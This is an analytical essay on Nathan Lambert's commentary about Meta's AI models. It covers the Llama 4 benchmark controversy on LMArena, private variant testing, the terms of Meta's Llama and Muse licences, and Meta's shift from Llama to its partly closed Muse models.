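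Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in a January 2026 interview with the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". He also said that Mark Zuckerberg had been very upset and had lost confidence in everyone involved.

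LeCun was leaving to start his own company and had little reason to protect Meta, and he was in a position to know. His remark supports Lambert's complaint and may widen it, because he referred to more than one benchmark, while Meta had disclosed a substitution only for LMArena. He doesn't name the others in the quoted remarks, which aren't an admission that Meta trained on test sets.

### Private testing on LMArena

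Experimental Maverick was one of many models Meta had tested on the site. Singh and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, published their critique at the end of April 2025. They had a stake in the matter because Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles. One co-author, Noah A. Smith, was affiliated with Ai2, where Lambert then worked.

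The team gathered records of two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, it collected 5,800 battles between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. It counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. A separate leaderboard for image tasks had another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43.

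A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score has an advantage even if the variants are equally good. Suppose it enters 27 identical models whose ratings vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. In the paper's terms, the expected value of the highest estimated rating is greater than that of any single estimate. Publishing only the highest rating breaks the Bradley-Terry assumption that a rating comes from a fair sample.

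The two sides disagreed widely about how large the advantage is. In the table, the last column applies the Elo formula to each estimate.

| Evidence | Comparison | Difference in points | Votes for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, simulation | Best of 10 variants against one | About 100 | 64% |
| Singh and colleagues, simulation | Best of 20 variants against one | About 50 | 57% |
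| Singh and colleagues, live test | Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 17 | 52% |
| Singh and colleagues, live test | Two versions of Aya Vision 32B | 38 | 55% |
| LMArena's analysis | 50 tests, 3,000 votes | About 11 | 52% |

The paper gives both of the figures in the first two rows, but they can't describe the same simulation, since testing more variants should raise the best score. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. That objection is right, and the 100-point figure is a poor guide to what Meta gained.

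The live tests are more informative. Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, but a company allowed to choose which score to publish can benefit from such noise. In the second test, nine models ranked between two different versions of Aya Vision 32B that had both looked like good candidates for release.

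LMArena's better argument was that new votes keep arriving after a release, so a lucky rating drifts back towards its true value. Real differences in what voters like remain, however, and the two sides disagreed about whether these should count. LMArena said it was good to help companies find their best model and, in a statement reported by The Decoder, called it "a positive thing" if testing helped models suit millions of people's preferences. Singh and colleagues replied, in effect, that a ranking is unfair when one company picks from dozens of candidates and another enters one, and that the voters' favourite may not be the better model for other work.

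To test that last point, the team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures, with none, 30 per cent or 70 per cent taken from arena conversations. As that share increased, the model's win rate against a small Llama 3.1 model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts, rose from 23.5 per cent to 42.7 and then 49.9 per cent. Its scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent. LMArena pointed out that an AI model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the gains might not carry over to human votes. The experiment shows that a model can improve greatly at arena-style prompts without learning more of what MMLU tests. It gives little support to Lambert's stronger claim that such tuning destroys other skills, though it didn't test mathematics or code separately.

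LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score, allow no withdrawals, and limit each provider to perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena agreed to state openly that every provider could test several variants. If a company had tested more than 10 in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes would correct a score that was high by luck, but a company would still gain an advantage by choosing among many variants that really differ.

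The paper doesn't establish how much Meta gained from its 27 attempts, because only LMArena and the companies concerned could see the private scores. In his May 2025 post on sycophancy, Lambert recommended the paper as a study of how companies exploit LMArena's lack of transparency "to potentially boost their scores". The word "potentially" fits the evidence better than "fake", which he had used a month earlier. He added that LMArena had responded in several ways to clarify matters.

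### Tuning to benchmarks after Llama 4

By October 2026 Lambert was writing about a different ranking, the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis had just revised it, and eight closed models now scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model due for an open-weight release. The new version relied more on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see. Some people took the wider gap between closed and open models as a sign that open-model developers had been training for the public benchmarks.

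Lambert agreed only in part. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, published on Interconnects on 28 October, he wrote that the old index had made open models look too good, but he also thought these models covered a narrower range of skills, especially in science. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning on tasks similar to those in the evaluations, and some open-model developers might have to wait for outside suppliers to provide such tasks.

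Lambert was also unsure that secrecy was the right remedy. Hidden questions make it harder, though not impossible, to produce matching training data, and they prevent outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. Because so much money depends on the results, he preferred benchmarks that many people could inspect. He calls tuning models to the tests "benchmaxxing", and wrote that developers of the best open models do it "a little" and developers of the worst do it "a lot", though the worst models get little attention anyway.

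## Meta's licences and open-model strategy

Anyone who downloads a Llama model must first accept Meta's licence. Meta has changed the terms several times since 2023, and Lambert has inferred from the changes what the company wants in return for giving its models away. When Llama 2 came out, he told Fortune (2023) that Meta had probably studied the competition and wanted "a little bit of control" over who used the model and for what.

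### What the licences allow

The table compares four Llama licences with the one for Muse Spark Open, a large open-weight model Meta released in October 2026.

| Model | Who needs a separate licence | Names and labels | Training other models on outputs | Use policy | Limits in the European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Copyright notice | Only Llama 2 and its derivatives | Yes | None |
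| Llama 3 | Same | "Built with" label; derived models' names begin with "Llama 3" | Only Llama 3 and its derivatives | Yes | None |
| Llama 3.1 | Same | "Built with Llama" label; names begin with "Llama" | Allowed, under the naming rule | Yes | None |
| Llama 4 | Same | Same as Llama 3.1 | Same as Llama 3.1 | Yes | No rights to multimodal models for residents and companies based there |
| Muse Spark Open | Companies that sell it as a hosted service and have over $20 million in yearly revenue | "Built with Muse Spark Open" label | Unclear, because the conditions extend to outputs | Yes; no military or critical infrastructure uses | None in Lambert's summary |

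The threshold of 700 million users affects only the very largest technology companies. Lambert wrote in a July 2024 Interconnects post, *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model*, that companies above it cannot use the model. This overstates the restriction. Under Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement*, such a company must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may refuse, and has no rights until Meta agrees. The clause had hardly changed since Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*. It applies only to user numbers in the month before the release, so a start-up that later grows past 700 million users keeps its rights to that version.

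Meta changed the rule on outputs much more. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, and the first two licences in the table forbade this for any model outside the Llama family. Lambert thought the ban worked against Meta, because Meta wanted the Llama name to spread and the ban blocked one of the main ways it could. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1, as *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) points out in a line-by-line comparison, and added a naming rule instead. For example, a university that trains a small chemistry model on answers from Llama 3.1 can use it in its own laboratories under any name, but if it puts the model online, the name has to begin with "Llama".

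Lambert saw the naming rule as an attempt to absorb other people's work into Meta's brand, and called the licence "closer to freeware than open-source". He also asked how Meta could let users own a model's outputs and then restrict what they name a dataset, though the rule covers only AI models. He expected most companies to comply because a name wasn't worth the legal risk, and thought the rule would hardly matter to the many that never release the models they build.

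Meta gave Europeans worse licence terms once Llama models could read images. In his Llama 4 review on Interconnects, Lambert wrote that people in the European Union could download the models but not use their vision features. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* is more restrictive, withholding the licence's basic rights to any multimodal Llama 4 model from people who live in the EU and companies based there. Scout and Maverick are both multimodal, so the clause, read literally, also rules out using them for text. Europeans may still use products that other companies build with the models. Lambert did not blame Meta alone, since many companies were struggling with the side effects of the EU's AI Act.

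Under Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open, a company needs a separate agreement only if it charges customers for access to a copy it hosts and its gross revenue over 12 months exceeds $20 million, according to Riley (2026) in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, gives the threshold as $20 million a month across a company's entire business, but the figure is annual. His version would raise the threshold to $240 million a year. It would also cover companies that build the model into their own software, which Riley reports they can do without a fee.

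The Llama threshold kept the models from very large companies that compete with Meta for users. The new threshold affects cloud companies that run models for others and charge by the token. Lambert notes that other developers of open models have added similar clauses to negotiate a share of the cloud companies' revenue.

### Why Meta gave its models away

Zuckerberg gave his reasons for releasing open models in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, which he published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Lambert discussed the essay on Interconnects the same day. Zuckerberg expected AI to become a computing platform like the Unix operating systems, which many people had built together. He argued that developers who ran an open model could keep their data private, control their own infrastructure and save money by training their own models.

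He also argued that open models were good for the world. He thought the existing ones made little difference to deliberate misuse, and that the debate should be about unintended harms, such as a model escaping human control. He said closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive, but would deprive start-ups, universities and small businesses of them. Lambert largely agreed. He thought that until someone could measure near-catastrophic risks, crippling open models in the United States would do far more harm than releasing them.

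Lambert explained Meta's open releases as an old strategy in the technology business, commoditizing complements. Two products are complements if people use them together, as with printers and ink, and a company that sells one gains when the other gets cheaper. Cheap models help Meta, which makes its money from advertising in its apps and uses AI to improve them, but hurt OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to models. By giving away a model about as good as theirs, Meta could push down the price of its rivals' main product without losing sales of its own. It could also adopt improvements made by outside developers.

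The immediate effect on prices was small. Hosts charged $3 to $9 per million input tokens and $3 to $15 per million output tokens for the largest Llama 3.1 model, while OpenAI charged $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Lambert expected organizations that already had suitable chips to run Llama for much less.

Lambert doubted that Meta could become the centre of open AI, as Zuckerberg seemed to want. Thousands of people can each contribute a small piece to an operating system, but a language model needs one organization to train it, at great expense. Meta also didn't own the tools that developers depend on most. Lambert ranked Nvidia's chips first, followed by CUDA (Nvidia's software for programming them), Hugging Face and then Llama. He thought Nvidia could buy Hugging Face and train a better model of its own more easily than Meta could acquire all of these layers, though regulators would probably stop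 either company from doing so.

Lambert also argued that users had little reason to stay with Llama once a better model appeared. He saw real lock-in at Hugging Face, his former employer, because most people used its software to load and train models. Llama 4 supported his point about Meta, since developers who found it disappointing could download a Qwen or DeepSeek model instead.

Lambert's last doubt was about money. He estimated that Llama 3 had cost somewhat more than $100 million, which was cheap for Meta. If each generation cost ten times as much as the last, the next would cost over $1 billion, and he expected shareholders to start objecting at that price.

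The two Llama 4 models that Meta released, Scout and Maverick, seem to have cost less to train than the largest Llama 3.1 model. Lambert usually estimates training computation by multiplying active parameters by training tokens. By that measure, Scout used about 11 per cent as much computation as the largest Llama 3.1 model, and Maverick about 6 per cent. But Meta trained both partly to imitate a third model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which had 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. Any fair estimate of Llama 4's cost has to include Behemoth.

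### Lambert's case against Llama 4's sizes

In April 2025 Lambert asked why Meta was designing models like OpenAI's and Google's when the users of Meta's models were hobbyists, researchers and businesses. A company that runs its own model for customers chooses a size that suits its data centres and keeps down the cost of each answer. The developer of an open model doesn't pay for the answers its users generate, and most of those users don't have data centres.

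To save memory, people who run models at home usually compress the parameters to 4 bits each, or half a byte, so a model needs about half as many gigabytes as it has billions of parameters, plus some room for the conversation:

| Model | Parameters in total | Active per token | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, smallest | 0.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.25 GB |
| Llama 3.1, smallest | 8 billion | 8 billion | 4 GB |
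| Qwen 2.5, second largest | 32 billion | 32 billion | 16 GB |
| Qwen 2.5, largest | 72 billion | 72 billion | 36 GB |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 55 GB |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 200 GB |

Home graphics cards rarely have more than 32 gigabytes of memory. Six of the seven Qwen 2.5 sizes fit on such a card, but neither Llama 4 model does, despite having few active parameters. Meta advertised that Scout fits on a single Nvidia H100, which is a data-centre chip.

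Lambert argued that the open standard has to be a family of solid models in many sizes, but doesn't have to be the best model overall. He saw far less competition there than in the market for very large models, where Meta had chosen to take on DeepSeek. He also worried that businesses wanting to run models on their own premises would be sensitive to the legal risk in Meta's licence. DeepSeek had just released its latest large model under the MIT licence, which puts no restrictions on what people build with it.

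Lambert's argument is convincing about what the open community needed, but he leaves out Meta's own use of the models. Meta pays for every answer its assistant gives to users of its apps, so it benefits from a model with few active parameters. Lambert wrote in the same review that Meta still seemed to care mainly about its own platforms. If so, the model sizes may have suited Meta but nobody else.

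Lambert concluded that "Llama is no longer the open standard", but gave no download or usage figures. His later writing supports the claim as far as quality is concerned. In October 2026 he estimated that, without two American releases that week, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. But he also wrote that Western models get far more adoption than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even when the Chinese models come out first. Llama may therefore have stayed popular for some time after it fell behind in quality.

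### From Behemoth to Muse Spark Open

When Meta released Scout and Maverick, it was still training Behemoth, which it described as one of the smartest models in the world. Lambert thought Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro already outclassed it. Meta never released Behemoth. In mid-2025 it formed a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang. Wang came from Scale AI, a data company that had worked on Llama 3.1's post-training, and his move followed a $14.3 billion deal between Meta and Scale, according to Batycka in *Why Meta’s Muse Spark ditched open-source AI*.

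The division's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4, and Meta did not release its weights. It led on some health and multimodal benchmarks but fell short in coding and agentic work, according to *Life After Llama*. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would include new open models.

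The first was Muse Glimmer, on 10 August, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on data from its Muse Spark models. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) describes how Meta cut the model's memory needs from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, mainly by compressing the weights to 4 bits, so that it runs on a single consumer graphics card. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use the model for any purpose and under any name. Glimmer thus addressed two of Lambert's complaints about Llama 4, though one model falls far short of Qwen's range of sizes.

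In September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had not decided whether to publish the model's weights but still planned to publish those of version 1.2. On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder, a stronger closed model, and three days later it released Muse Spark Open. According to *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026), Wang said then that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", citing safety and capabilities.

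Constantin also points to a legal advantage. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open models from some of the documentation they must otherwise give the authorities, unless a model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". A company can therefore benefit from the exemption by opening its weaker models while keeping its strongest closed. This argument fits Muse Glimmer better than Muse Spark Open, whose licence restricts both hosting and use and so may not count as free and open.

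Meta's business interests have changed as well. According to Lambert, Meta could afford to make models cheap in 2024 because it didn't sell them. It now offers developers its Muse models through an API, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If it hopes to earn much from this, it has less reason to give its best model away.

LeCun's interview is the most direct evidence that the LMArena dispute influenced Meta's decisions. He said Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved with Llama 4, which would help explain why Meta built a new division under an outsider. It doesn't explain why the division kept its first model closed. Ars Technica called Muse Spark a clean break from Llama and mentioned that the older models had a middling reception among users and in independent rankings, which is a broader problem than one misleading score.

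### Lambert's verdict on Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and accepts up to a million tokens of text, images, audio or video. Because it came out after version 1.3, some people suspected that it was a model Meta had damaged during safety training. Lambert thought it was much more likely to be version 1.2 with extra safety training, which had lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by only one point. Riley confirms that Meta started from version 1.2.

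Lambert called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin" and judged that it had helped roughly halve the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. He still placed it behind two Chinese models from that summer, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Meta's own results, as Riley reports them, are largely consistent with this. Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, while Kimi K3 scored 85. On JobBench, a test of agentic work, it scored 61.8, about twice as much as the American open models Meta listed. It came first with 89.2 on MCP-Atlas, where a model has to work out which of 220 software tools to use for a task.

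Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that people should be free to run advanced models anywhere, including at home, and that open weights help safety research. Wang added that most of the world's AI will run on open models and that these should be American, which is close to Lambert's view. The post also says that Meta wants everyone to have access to the best models, which is odd because Meta had launched a better model three days earlier and kept it closed.

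Meta ran the model on two linked Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 4 bits per parameter, the whole model takes up about 408 gigabytes, but the active parameters for one token take up only 21. The computer's chip can read 1.2 terabytes a second, enough to read 21 gigabytes about 57 times. With a dense model of the same size, it would generate about three tokens a second. If home users can afford the memory, mixture-of-experts models can therefore suit them better than Lambert's Llama 4 review suggested, but few of the hobbyists he was defending could buy two such machines.

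Lambert thought the licence was the factor most likely to hold the model back. Its conditions extend to outputs and derived models, so developers can't be sure whether they are allowed to train other models on the model's answers, although the licence does allow internal research and applications. He admitted that people had not chosen models based on their licences, that almost nobody follows the labelling rules, and that Meta would probably pursue only the worst violations. Even so, he called complex custom licences an unnecessary strategic risk for a company trying to win back users. Meta had already done without one for Glimmer two months earlier.
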